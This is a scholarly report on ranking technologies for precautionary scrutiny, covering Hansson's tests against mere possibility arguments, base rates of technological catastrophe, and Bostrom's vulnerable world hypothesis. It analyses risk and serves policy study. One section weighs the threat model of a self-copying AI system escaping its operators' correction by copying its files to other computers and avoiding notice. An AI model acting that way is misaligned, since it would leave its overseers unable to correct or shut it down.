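# Deciding which technologies deserve priority caution: base rates and proportionality

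## Why the possibility of catastrophe does not rank technologies

Governments inspect nuclear reactors and require trials of new medicines, but they let a new kind of bicycle or spreadsheet reach the public with little scrutiny. A technology gets *priority caution* when it receives more scrutiny, restriction or safety spending than technologies get by default. One can imagine almost any technology causing a catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale, so the possibility is no basis for deciding where to be careful first, although people who call for priority caution often cite it. Philosophers, forecasters and regulators have looked for a basis that works in disputes over chemicals, the climate, nanotechnology and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI).

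### Four stories with the same ending

Four technologies illustrate the problem: vaccination, self-replicating nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines that build copies of themselves), engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered in a laboratory) and advanced AI (systems that match or outperform people at most intellectual work). For each, one can tell a one-sentence story that ends in catastrophe.

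- *Vaccination:* a vaccine keeps infected people alive without stopping them from infecting others, so a strain that used to kill its hosts too quickly to spread now travels round the world and kills those who never had the vaccine.
- *Self-replicating nanotechnology:* someone loses control of a microscopic machine that copies itself out of whatever it touches, and the copies eat through the living world (the "grey goo" scenario).
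- *Engineered pathogens:* researchers make a virus more contagious in order to study it, a worker carries it home, and it reaches every continent before anyone has a treatment.
- *Advanced AI:* an AI system lowers the temperature of the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and humanity dies as a side effect.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a sceptical essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the AI story as an example of how forecasters reasoned in a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, though the story may look like a caricature.

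No known law of nature forbids any of the four, and all four end in catastrophe, so a reader who had only these sentences could not rank them. Ranking them by how well experiments support the mechanism would put vaccination first, which hardly anyone would accept. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) studied Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. They infected groups of ten vaccinated or unvaccinated chicks with very lethal strains and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds. With the two most lethal strains, the unvaccinated infected chicks died within ten days, before they had shed much virus, and none of their companions caught it. The vaccinated chicks lived for thirty days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died.

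The first half of the vaccination story has happened in chickens. Read and colleagues do not conclude that vaccination produced the lethal strains, since poultry farming changed in many other ways over the same decades, and they note that the vaccines cut the industry's losses enormously. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, do treat the vaccine as the cause, and ask whether a human vaccine could do the same. They find that it could, but under narrower conditions than earlier theory suggested. They also note that the change in chickens took a decade or two, while people have used several vaccines for close to a century without any major rise in the deadliness of the diseases concerned (whooping cough may be a mild exception). Vaccination belongs lower on the list because of this record and the lives that vaccines save, both of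 which the one-sentence story omits.

The nearest precedent for pathogens is the influenza of 1977. A strain that had vanished from humans in 1957 returned and spread worldwide. Its genes were almost identical to those of samples from around 1950, which suggests that it had been frozen in the meantime. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes its return to an accidental release during laboratory work. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* also favours a laboratory accident but allows that the strain may have escaped from a live vaccine trial, in which case the event would count against vaccines as well as laboratories. It is a precedent for worldwide spread more than for catastrophe, since the infections in young people, who had no immunity, were mostly mild. Grey goo lacks even this kind of precedent, and which past events resemble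 the arrival of advanced AI is disputed.

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thinks that stories convey a danger well but predict badly, because most are far too specific to be probable and follow short, simple chains of causes, while real events have several causes at once. Simple arithmetic supports his point about specificity. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the step before it has happened, the whole story has about a 3% chance of coming true (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Adding a sixth such step makes the story more vivid but halves its probability. The catastrophe itself may still be likely, since many different stories could lead to it, and showing that the cold-computer story is silly rules out only one of them.

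### Possible, plausible, probable

A harm is *possible* if nothing we know rules it out. For example, a meteorite could hit a parked car tonight. A harm is *plausible* if there are good reasons to take it seriously, such as a known mechanism or a close precedent. Brake failure is plausible when a mechanic finds a crack in the brake hose. Risk analysts call a harm *probable* when the evidence supports a numerical estimate of its likelihood and that estimate is large enough to matter. Collisions are probable in this sense because insurers know roughly how many drivers have one each year.

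People easily mistake the plausible for the probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, analogy, precedent and explanatory power, and he insists that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable. We can understand exactly how something would happen and still expect that it never will. A human version of the Marek's disease story roughly fits this description. Grey goo is little more than a possibility. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, observed that nobody knew whether self-replicating nanosystems would ever be feasible.

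Decision theorists speak of *risk* when a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in car insurance. They speak of *uncertainty* when she knows the outcomes but cannot assign them reliable probabilities, and of *ignorance* when she does not know all the possible outcomes. Hansson thinks that we usually know even less about unbuilt technologies than the term "uncertainty" implies, because we are also unsure which options exist and which experts to believe. He applies this to predicted benefits as well as dangers. Enthusiasts who promised that nanotechnology would cure cancer and supply cheap solar energy were also guessing. He found that enthusiasts and critics each noticed the uncertainty in the other side's predictions but tended to play down the uncertainty in their own.

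### A vocabulary from car insurance

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a new customer is to crash. She looks at comparable drivers, such as everyone who lives in the same city. This group of past cases is her *reference class*. If 50 out of every 1,000 of them crashed last year, the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in the group, is 5 percent a year. Until she learns more about this customer, 5 percent is also her *prior*, the probability she holds before considering evidence about the specific case. She would then raise her estimate if the customer had three speeding fines, or lower it if he had a clean record for ten years.

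An insurer estimating a driver's accident risk can choose among several comparison groups, or reference classes, such as drivers of the same age or owners of the same model of car. AI as Normal Technology estimates that this choice might shift the result by about 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could have been classed as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own base rate. For a technology with no close precedent, the choice may largely determine the estimate before anyone looks at evidence. AI as Normal Technology argues that human extinction through AI has no usable reference class, though Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several in *AI Reference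 Classes*, including the share of large animal species that died out soon after humans arrived.

*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an accident costs $6,000 on average, the customer's expected loss is 0.05 × $6,000, or $300 a year, and the insurer must charge more than that to stay in business. The formula also shows why the four stories do little to rank the technologies. If each ends with the death of everyone, the harm is the same size in all four, and their expected losses can differ only through their probabilities, which the stories don't include. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction has an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01 percent chance has one of 800,000.

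*Proportionality* is the requirement that a precaution fit the plausibility and severity of the threat and be no more burdensome than necessary. Wearing a seat belt easily meets this requirement, but paying $5,000 a year to insure a $3,000 car does not, and neither does giving up driving because some drivers crash.

### Why anyone needs a ranking

Attention is too limited for us to be careful about everything. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose early writing on nanotechnology had introduced the idea of grey goo, came to regret its fame. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition over the technology. By then he was arguing that molecular-scale manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and would be simpler and more efficient without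 them.

Public money and tolerance for restrictions are also limited. Governments spend little on the danger of alien invasion, an example from AI as Normal Technology, although nobody can rule it out. The same essay argues that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and better reasons when the burdens fall unevenly. Restricting the open release of AI models would create such uneven burdens, because some companies and users depend on these models and others never use them. If a government demanded sacrifices of this kind for every danger someone had thought of, the public would stop listening when a danger did warrant them.

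Caution can also do damage directly. A health ministry that suspended a vaccine because of what happened to the chickens would expose people to the disease that the vaccine prevents. Hansson imagines someone stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ because the devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use. That decision should also take into account the patients whom the devices might have cured. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes from this kind of argument that a strong enough rule of precaution forbids everything, including precaution. But waiting for proof can also do harm. With asbestos, the standard case, it was often too late to prevent the harm by the time anyone had scientific proof that it damaged the lungs. The order of priorities matters because misplaced caution and misplaced confidence can both kill people.

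### Two uses of "everything is dangerous"

Hansson describes an argument in which one person warns another that cigarettes can kill. The smoker answers that thousands of things could kill him, including eggs, meat and milk according to recent newspaper reports, and that he cannot give up all of them. The first person replies that the dangers in food are quite uncertain, whereas about half of all smokers die early because they smoke.

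The smoker may be asking what sets cigarettes apart from eggs. That is a fair question for someone who has said only that cigarettes "can" kill, and the mortality figure answers it. He may instead be dismissing the warning, reasoning that because many things could kill him, he need not worry about this one. Many things could kill him, but his conclusion does not follow, because the fact that eggs and cigarettes can both kill does not show that they are equally dangerous.

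The *everything-is-dangerous objection* has the same ambiguity. It holds that because any technology could cause catastrophe, the possibility gives no reason to single one out. That is correct, but it does not follow that there is no reason of any kind to single one out, because the failure of one argument does not rule out others.

In *Morbid Thinking*, on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan lists industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration, credits each with wonders "so far", and attaches a nightmare to each. He argues that inventing nightmares is no reason to act without probabilities. He suspects that most people pick their serious nightmares on ideological grounds, and he asks the "selectively morbid" why the nightmares they worry about are more compelling than the ones they ignore. His own answer starts from the rarity of disasters and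 the length of the good record, and it leans towards reassurance. But it rests on frequencies, which an opponent can dispute, rather than on how many nightmares people can imagine.

His question is equally awkward for people who dismiss every catastrophic scenario, since they also need a reason for treating the cases alike. Many on both sides may be answering from temperament. *The technology bucket error* (2023) describes people in the AI safety debate as taking sides partly according to their general attitude to technology. That attitude is a poor guide because technology includes both vaccines and engineered viruses.

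People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. AI as Normal Technology puts it on those who want policies that restrict freedom. Supporters of the *precautionary principle* reply that waiting for proof of harm is how the asbestos mistake came about. The principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before science has established it. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes splitting the burden, so that those who want regulation bring at least some evidence of serious harm and those who want to go ahead supply information about their activities. This seems the most workable of the three approaches, because developers often know things about their technology that outsiders cannot find out, and a rule of "safe until someone proves otherwise" gives them a motive not to look for harm.

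### What a criterion has to settle

Whoever carries the burden of proof, a usable criterion must first separate dangers specific to the technology from those that could be attributed to nearly any other. Hansson has proposed two tests for this. The dangers that remain need a starting probability, which requires counting how often past technologies have caused catastrophe. Few technologies are average, so the next step is to decide which features, such as the ability to copy itself, justify moving a particular technology away from that base rate. Warnings are evidence too, but how much weight they deserve depends on how many past warnings were false alarms and how many true ones people ignored.

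The report then covers how forecasters and governments have tried to compare hazards, when a small probability deserves action given the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it, and how to choose a precaution that fits. The objection that every technology is dangerous comes after these topics, because they make it much easier to judge whether that objection undercuts concern about AI in particular.

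## Separating specific dangers from bare possibilities

People sometimes conclude that a technology should stop, or go ahead, only because something could follow from it. Hansson calls this a *mere possibility argument*. He studied such arguments because debates about nanotechnology consisted of little else. They come in two forms:

- *Negative:* A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so nobody should do A.
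- *Positive:* A can lead to B, and B should happen, so somebody should do A.

Developing nanotechnology might lead to a new means of controlling people's minds, or to tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Anyone who thinks a mere possibility of harm or benefit is enough to decide the matter would have to both stop nanotechnology and develop it.

People can also construct such arguments without limit, because actions have so many unpredictable effects. Almost any action, or a decision not to act, could start a social conflict that ends in war. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that any new medical treatment could have an unforeseen lethal side effect and that terrorists could find a use for any new device. People hear about only a small and possibly biased sample of the possibilities that someone could construct. If only one side of a dispute has money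 or passion, the public may get the impression that all the possibilities favor that side.

Some mere possibility arguments are sound. In an example of Hansson's, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down. Pulling the trigger has no benefit comparable to staying alive, and he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. With the drug-carrying devices, the chance that they are toxic has to be weighed against the chance that they cure people. The pistol example shows that a bare possibility can be enough when there is nothing of similar weight on the other side, and Hansson's two tests are ways of checking whether there is. It does not show that every tiny chance of an enormous harm deserves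 action, because few precautions involve giving up so little.

### Looking for an opposite effect

The *test of alternative effects* applies when someone argues against an action, A, because it can lead to a harm, B. The argument fails if A could also have a good effect, B′, that is at least as plausible as B if A goes ahead, and at least as urgent to bring about as B is to avoid. For instance, a person who fears brain implants that control behaviour should also consider implants that give disabled people back their movement and sensation. If the good and the harm are equally urgent, they cancel out, which removes the reason to stop but doesn't give a reason to go ahead.

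Hansson applies the test to insect-sized flying robots, which critics of nanotechnology feared armies would use for attacks. The robots could also gather intelligence, which might prevent wars if states that can observe each other's forces are less likely to fight. The critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and the defender can reply that robot spies would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open, but he points out that each side needs a controversial assumption. The defender assumes that mutual intelligence makes war less likely, and the critic assumes that better weapons make war more likely or worse. People can investigate these assumptions, which is more useful than comparing how frightening or exciting the robots sound.

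### Looking for another cause

Under the *test of alternative causes*, a possible harm is not a reason to avoid a technology if that harm, or one just as bad, is at least as plausible without the technology. Hansson's example is the "nano divide", the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between people who have access to it and people who do not. Such divides already exist in sanitation, food, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology is likely to open another, including whatever governments might fund instead of nanotechnology.

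The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Some enthusiasts argued for nanotechnology because it could make desalination cheap, but nobody knew whether a cheap method would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. Until someone outlined a credible method, that hope was at most a reason to fund science in general.

The smoker who answered a warning about cigarettes by listing dangerous foods was naming other things that could kill him. His answer fails because, given the mortality figure, an early death is less plausible without cigarettes than with them. The condition "not less plausible" is meant to stop people from using bare possibilities to override evidence about likelihood.

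The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism illustrates how to combine evidence with the two tests. Studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. An opponent can still say that the vaccine might cause autism in some unknown way. Hansson replies that in this sense a merry-go-round ride or strawberry ice cream might cause it too, and that the vaccine might equally well protect against autism.

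### The five-step procedure

By 2011 the two tests had become one step in a longer procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions, including ones that nobody has raised.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the surviving arguments are, by whether the danger is new, whether it has limits in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems.
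5. Choose an option by *hypothetical retrospection*, which means judging the decision as if looking back on it from several possible futures.

The second step can depend on the research that a warning would stop. In 1969 a letter in the journal *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed polymer of water, might grow until it had replaced all the ordinary water on Earth. Scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, observes that if scientists had heeded the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and we might still not know whether polywater exists.

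The marks of seriousness in the fourth step go back to a 1996 paper and are meant for cases in which people worry about dangers they cannot yet describe. Hansson first requires an asymmetry between the options. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war by some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. In contrast, releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one brings much more uncertainty than leaving the worms alone. Hansson thinks it would not be irrational to refuse the new worm because of possible effects that nobody had thought of, even if biologists had answered every specific worry about it.

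Asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient, so he adds the three marks. The first is *novelty*, since unknown dangers come mainly from untested phenomena. Putting a new substance into the stratosphere is more novel than building another bridge. The second is *the absence of limits in space or time*, which makes global emissions and long-lasting pesticides worse than a local spill. The third is *interference with a complex system in balance*, such as an ecosystem or the atmosphere, whose balance may be impossible to restore. He suggests, more tentatively, that economies are also such systems.

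Hansson argues from experience that ecosystems withstand some kinds of disturbance and not others. This answers the objection that if causation is chaotic, no system is safe from anything, and a small change to the liturgy of the Church of England might trigger an ecological disaster in Africa. The answer is convincing, but it relies on the record of what has happened, so logic alone cannot separate specific dangers from bare possibilities.

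An example from Hansson's (2007) *Hypothetical Retrospection* helps explain the fifth step. A factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If no fire breaks out, he can still defend the purchase, because there might have been one. If a fire does break out, he may wish he had bought a sprinkler system, which would have worked better but cost far more. He can still defend his decision not to buy one, since a fire was improbable and he needed the money elsewhere. In both cases, he judges himself by what he knew when he decided. This differs from avoiding regret, because people can regret a decision that was right at the time, such as not investing their savings in a risky company that later boomed.

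The working rule is to find, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. If some option is morally acceptable from every viewpoint, choose it. If none is, let *f*(*a*, *v*) stand for how far option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from future viewpoint *v*, and choose the option whose highest value of *f* is lowest. With invented scores, the factory owner's choice might look like this:

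| Option | Seen from a future without a fire | Seen from a future with a fire | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Fire alarm | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sprinklers | 5 | 0 | 5 |

He should buy the alarm. The scores reflect probabilities, so the alarm gets only a 2 in the future with a fire because he had good reason to think a fire unlikely. A rule based only on the worst physical outcome, however improbable, would have favoured the sprinklers.

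### Whether AI could provoke a war

Hansson uses war as an example of a harm that could follow from almost anything, and the bare claim that AI could provoke a war fails both tests. AI might start a war, but it might also help states check that a rival is keeping to an arms treaty, and the claim gives no reason to find the first more plausible than the second. A decision not to develop AI could also lead to war, for example if a state without AI felt threatened by one that had developed it. The claim fails at the second step because it includes no mechanism for scientists to evaluate.

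A defender of the claim can make it more specific. Suppose that a state lets an AI system launch missiles without human approval, and the system mistakes a flock of birds for an attack. An officer could also misread a screen, so the technology is not the only possible cause of a mistaken launch. But an officer can wait, phone a colleague or refuse to act, and automatic launch removes those options. If they prevent some wars, the danger is greater with the technology than without it, and the claim passes the test of alternative causes.

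The test of alternative effects is harder to pass, because the system might make fewer mistakes than a tired officer. The result depends on how plausible that is, which trials can only partly settle because nobody can rehearse a real nuclear crisis.

Making the claim specific has also changed its subject from AI to automatic missile launch. If the specific claim withstands scrutiny, it is a reason to keep a person in charge of the missiles, but it has no bearing on translation software.

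### Whether a system that copies itself could escape correction

The second claim is that an AI system able to copy itself could escape correction. If its operators switched it off or retrained it, copies on other computers would carry on unchanged. This claim does include a mechanism, and engineers can test separately whether a system can obtain its own files, find computers to run them on and avoid notice. It is harder to establish whether a system would do these things against its operators' wishes outside a test.

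Copying can also make correction easier, because operators can replace a faulty system with an earlier backup. But they can make the backup themselves, so this benefit does not depend on the system's ability to copy itself. Few benefits seem to depend on that ability, so the claim does well on the test of alternative effects. It is weaker as an argument against advanced AI as a whole, because advanced AI might also find cures for diseases, and someone with only bare possibilities to go on cannot say that the cures are less plausible than the escape.

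The result of the test for alternative causes depends on how we describe the harm. If the harm is that something spreads and nobody can recall it, AI is not needed to cause it. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s, and invasive species have spread for much longer. But an ordinary worm can do only what its author programmed, so it is not an alternative cause of a harm in which a system detects attempts to remove it and finds new ways round them.

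People could also lose control of a single AI system that never copied itself, if they became so dependent on it that they were afraid to switch it off. Preventing copying would therefore not be enough to keep AI under control. But a second way for something to go wrong normally adds to the danger, so losing control is still more plausible with copying than without it, and the claim passes.

The absence of limits is the mark of seriousness that fits best, because copies could run wherever there were suitable computers and would not wear out. Interference with complex systems fits less clearly. Removing the copies might mean shutting down networks that banks and hospitals use, but people built those networks and have some practice in restoring them. How much self-copying has mattered in past catastrophes is a separate question.

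In hypothetical retrospection, a ban on every system that might copy itself would be hardest to defend if such systems proved easy to correct and the ban had delayed new medicines. Allowing them without restriction would be hardest to defend if one escaped and people asked why nobody had secured the files. A developer who had kept the files and spare computing power out of the system's reach could give the same defense as the factory owner in either future. That option looks best if the safeguards work and cost little, and both conditions need evidence.

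### The limits of screening

The procedure removes arguments but does not assign probabilities to those that remain. Arguments about both grey goo and engineered pathogens would remain. Grey goo might look more serious, because it is newer than any virus and would have no obvious limits, although only pathogens have a precedent. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such symmetrical arguments "weak and preliminary", because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. He suggests using them as a heuristic for building better arguments. Hansson himself presented the two tests as only a beginning.

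Numerical estimates of risk can be far off, which is a reason to avoid them, but they can also be definite enough for experience to correct. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, recalls that an influential American report of 1975 predicted one core meltdown in every 20,000 reactor-years. About 15,000 reactor-years of experience have included ten meltdowns, or one in every 1,500, about thirteen times the predicted rate.

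A deeper difficulty is that the condition "not less plausible" seems to bring likelihood back in. Hansson denies this in a note, saying that the condition holds if the opposite effect is at least as plausible as the harm, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. The second clause avoids probabilities, but it allows a warning to be dismissed because too little is known. If nobody can tell whether an automatic launch system would make more mistakes than an officer, the possibility that it would make fewer cancels the possibility that it would make more. The less anyone knows about a technology, the easier such cancelling becomes, and the tests are meant for poorly understood technologies. A cautious user could instead require positive reason to think the opposite effect at least as plausible before dismissing a warning.

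Even then, someone has to judge plausibility. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that the problem gets worse when people judge what is plausible within an imagined future that is itself only more or less plausible. He calls this "plausibility squared". Judging whether a future AI system would resist being switched off is an example, since the answer depends on how people will have built and trained the system. Hopster, in *Future value change*, finds a similar problem in predicting how moral values will shift. He thinks far-fetched possibilities should be excluded, but that philosophers lack a clear account of where to draw the line.

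Whether something is new also depends on how it is described. Before building more powerful particle accelerators, physicists sometimes feared that the new energies might create a form of matter that would absorb every atom of the Earth. Collisions at those energies were new to the laboratory, but particles from space with the same or higher energies strike the planet constantly. It was right to describe the collisions as familiar events on Earth, because the feared effect depended on the particles' energy and not on what had accelerated them.

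The same approach helps with AI. Programs that copy themselves have existed for decades, but the danger depends on a program also planning around attempts to remove it. We have no record of harmless exposure to such programs comparable to the planet's long exposure to particles from space. Familiarity doesn't guarantee safety either, since people had burned coal for centuries before scientists worked out what it was doing to the climate.

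## How often past technologies have caused catastrophe

Ranking the dangers that survive Hansson's tests requires a starting probability, and history is the obvious place to look for one. No technology has driven humanity extinct, but that doesn't justify a base rate of zero, which is what dividing extinctions by the number of past inventions gives. A new driver with a one in a thousand chance of crashing on each journey would very probably complete 81 journeys without a crash.

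### Turning a record of zeros into a rate

Statisticians can treat each past invention as a trial with the same unknown probability, *p*, of causing extinction. They describe what they believe about *p* before looking at the record with a curve such as the *beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The two numbers work like counts of imaginary past cases: *a* extinctions and *b* harmless inventions. The expected value of *p* is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each real harmless invention adds one to *b*, so after *n* of them the expected rate is

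*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

People who want to assume as little as possible often use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For *n* = 81, it gives an estimate of 1/83, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1, and gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

The record also sets an upper bound on *p*. If *p* were 3.6%, the chance of 81 harmless inventions in a row would be 0.964⁸¹, or about 5%. Someone who starts from the uniform prior can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3.6%. The record rules out a rate of 20%, because the chance of 81 harmless inventions in a row would then be about one in 70 million.

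The weakness of the method is that both priors begin with an expected rate of 50%. Hardly anyone thinks that the next worrying invention is as likely as not to kill everybody. More sceptical priors give very different answers:

| Prior | Expected rate before the record | Expected rate after 81 harmless inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.012% |
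| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.0099% |

The first and last answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although all four use the same history. Because the record contains no extinctions, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. When *n* is much larger than *a* and *b*, the rate is roughly *a*/*n*, so halving *a* roughly halves the answer. The person in the last row is as sure of her estimate of one in 10,000 as if she had already watched 10,000 inventions, so 81 more barely change it. The clean record is good evidence against high rates, but we can't tell from it whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a million.

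### Counting the inventions that seemed threatening

The number 81 is implied by a result in a 2023 study that looked for base rates for superhuman AI, meaning AI more capable than people in general. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. He then applied the Jeffreys prior, which makes the expected rate 1/(2 + 2*n*). He counted in three ways, and for the first fifty years after an invention they gave these results:

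| What he counted | Number implied | Expected rate of extinction | Rate that would make the clean record a 1% fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Past inventions he would have found threatening, judging by the share of today's emerging technologies with a plausible extinction story | about 7 | 6.33% | 48.7% |

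The tenfold gap between the lowest and highest rates comes entirely from how technologies are counted. For example, one person may count dynamite, the machine gun and the hydrogen bomb as three technologies, while another counts them as a single category, and no fact about the inventions determines who is right. Counting them as three assumes that each carried an independent chance of catastrophe, which is doubtful if the same habits and institutions kept all three in check.

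Deciding which inventions seemed threatening is also a matter of judgment. Freitas-Groff had to guess what a reasonable observer would have feared at the time, and he calls his definitions subjective. His guess depended on how well he could imagine an invention causing catastrophe. A person who can easily imagine how the railway could have ended humanity will list more inventions, which raises *n* and lowers the expected rate for the next threatening invention, so a less imaginative person should be more worried by the same history.

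Classifying a technology as "harmless" also requires a judgment about whether it could still cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons have existed for more than eighty years and count as a case without catastrophe, but the countries that own them could still use them.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating these results as something like an upper limit, because they leave out everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. That is reasonable for an average invention on his list, but AI may not be average, so 6.33% isn't necessarily an upper limit for AI.

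### The other reference classes

The inventions were only one part of the collection. For each reference class, Freitas-Groff looked for one or both of two outcomes, which were human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. Where he could, he estimated them for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole life of the technology. He gave more weight to the classes that he found more convincing, with newly capable species first and known extinction threats second. The fifty-year results for extinction include the following:

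| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

*Newly capable species.* The 67% figure is the share of genera (groups of related species) of very large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. The share of species was 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other that had caused extinctions, so he also divided the 50% by eight, which gives about 6%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species gives about 0.1%. He added mammals that people had brought to islands, which, like AI, arrive suddenly with unfamiliar abilities. Each introduced predator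 raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

To get a fifty-year figure from prehistory, he had to decide how fast AI would act. He split the weight equally between two assumptions: that AI would work at the pace of a biological species and so cause no extinctions in fifty years, and that its faster computing would let it do in fifty years what took humans millennia.

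Large animals seem to have fared worse where humans appeared suddenly. Humans wiped out an estimated 62–80% of them in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived from elsewhere, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where people and animals had a longer history together. If AI is at all like a new species, this is a reason to worry more about it arriving abruptly than gradually.

*Known extinction threats* are dangers whose probability someone has estimated with some basis in data, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. The chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. The highest figure in the class, 0.056% over fifty years, is for terrorists killing eight billion people with a pathogen. Freitas-Groff expects these figures to understate the risk from AI, because killing every last person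 by accident is hard and a system that pursues goals might keep going until everyone was dead. He adds that they might instead overstate it, because scientists have examined these threats more thoroughly than the one from AI.

*Product defects.* More than half of American car models (58.5%) are recalled within fifty years, while the chance of dying from recalled meat is about one in five billion. Neither outcome closely resembles human extinction, and he considers this class one of the least informative. He includes it because some readers may find it more persuasive than he does.

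Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a prior of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The tables behind this range cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so the 2070 date fits only if it arrives very soon. A later arrival would leave less time for extinction to occur before 2070.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of average. His overall arithmetic mean is 3.75%, and his geometric mean is 0.03%. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates, but their geometric mean is 0.1%, which is a hundred times smaller than the first and a hundred times larger than the second. Someone who thinks one of the classes is right, but doesn't know which, has reason to use the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean makes more sense for someone who regards them all as noisy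 measurements of the same thing. No agreed rule exists for deciding between these views, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

Freitas-Groff puts the prior for the share of human resources that AI would control at 5–60%, and was surprised by how far this exceeded the figures for extinction. Humans use about half of the world's land, companies own about half of its assets, and past inventions have often transformed societies without killing everyone in them. The estimates for control do not measure harm, since people could benefit from AI that ran much of the economy on their instructions. But they do mean that low rates of extinction are not enough reason for reassurance, because people could survive and still lose control over their future.

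### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or unless people do something extraordinary to prevent it. Humanity has pulled out many white and grey balls but no black one, and it cannot put a ball back. Bostrom doubts that good technology policy explains why no black ball has come out, and writes that "We have just been lucky."

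Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. Luckily, it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass and metal, and a few people would have destroyed cities out of greed, hatred or curiosity.

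He calls the idea that the urn contains at least one black ball the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. He counts a catastrophe as severe enough if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all sure that it is false.

Small chances of catastrophe add up over many draws from the urn, which a rate per invention can obscure. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* inventions are all harmless after *n* harmless ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 81 harmless inventions, the chance that the next 81 are also harmless is 82/163, or about one half. With a prior like the one in the last row of the first table, it would be about 99%. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) also uses the urn to quantify catastrophic risk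 from invention.

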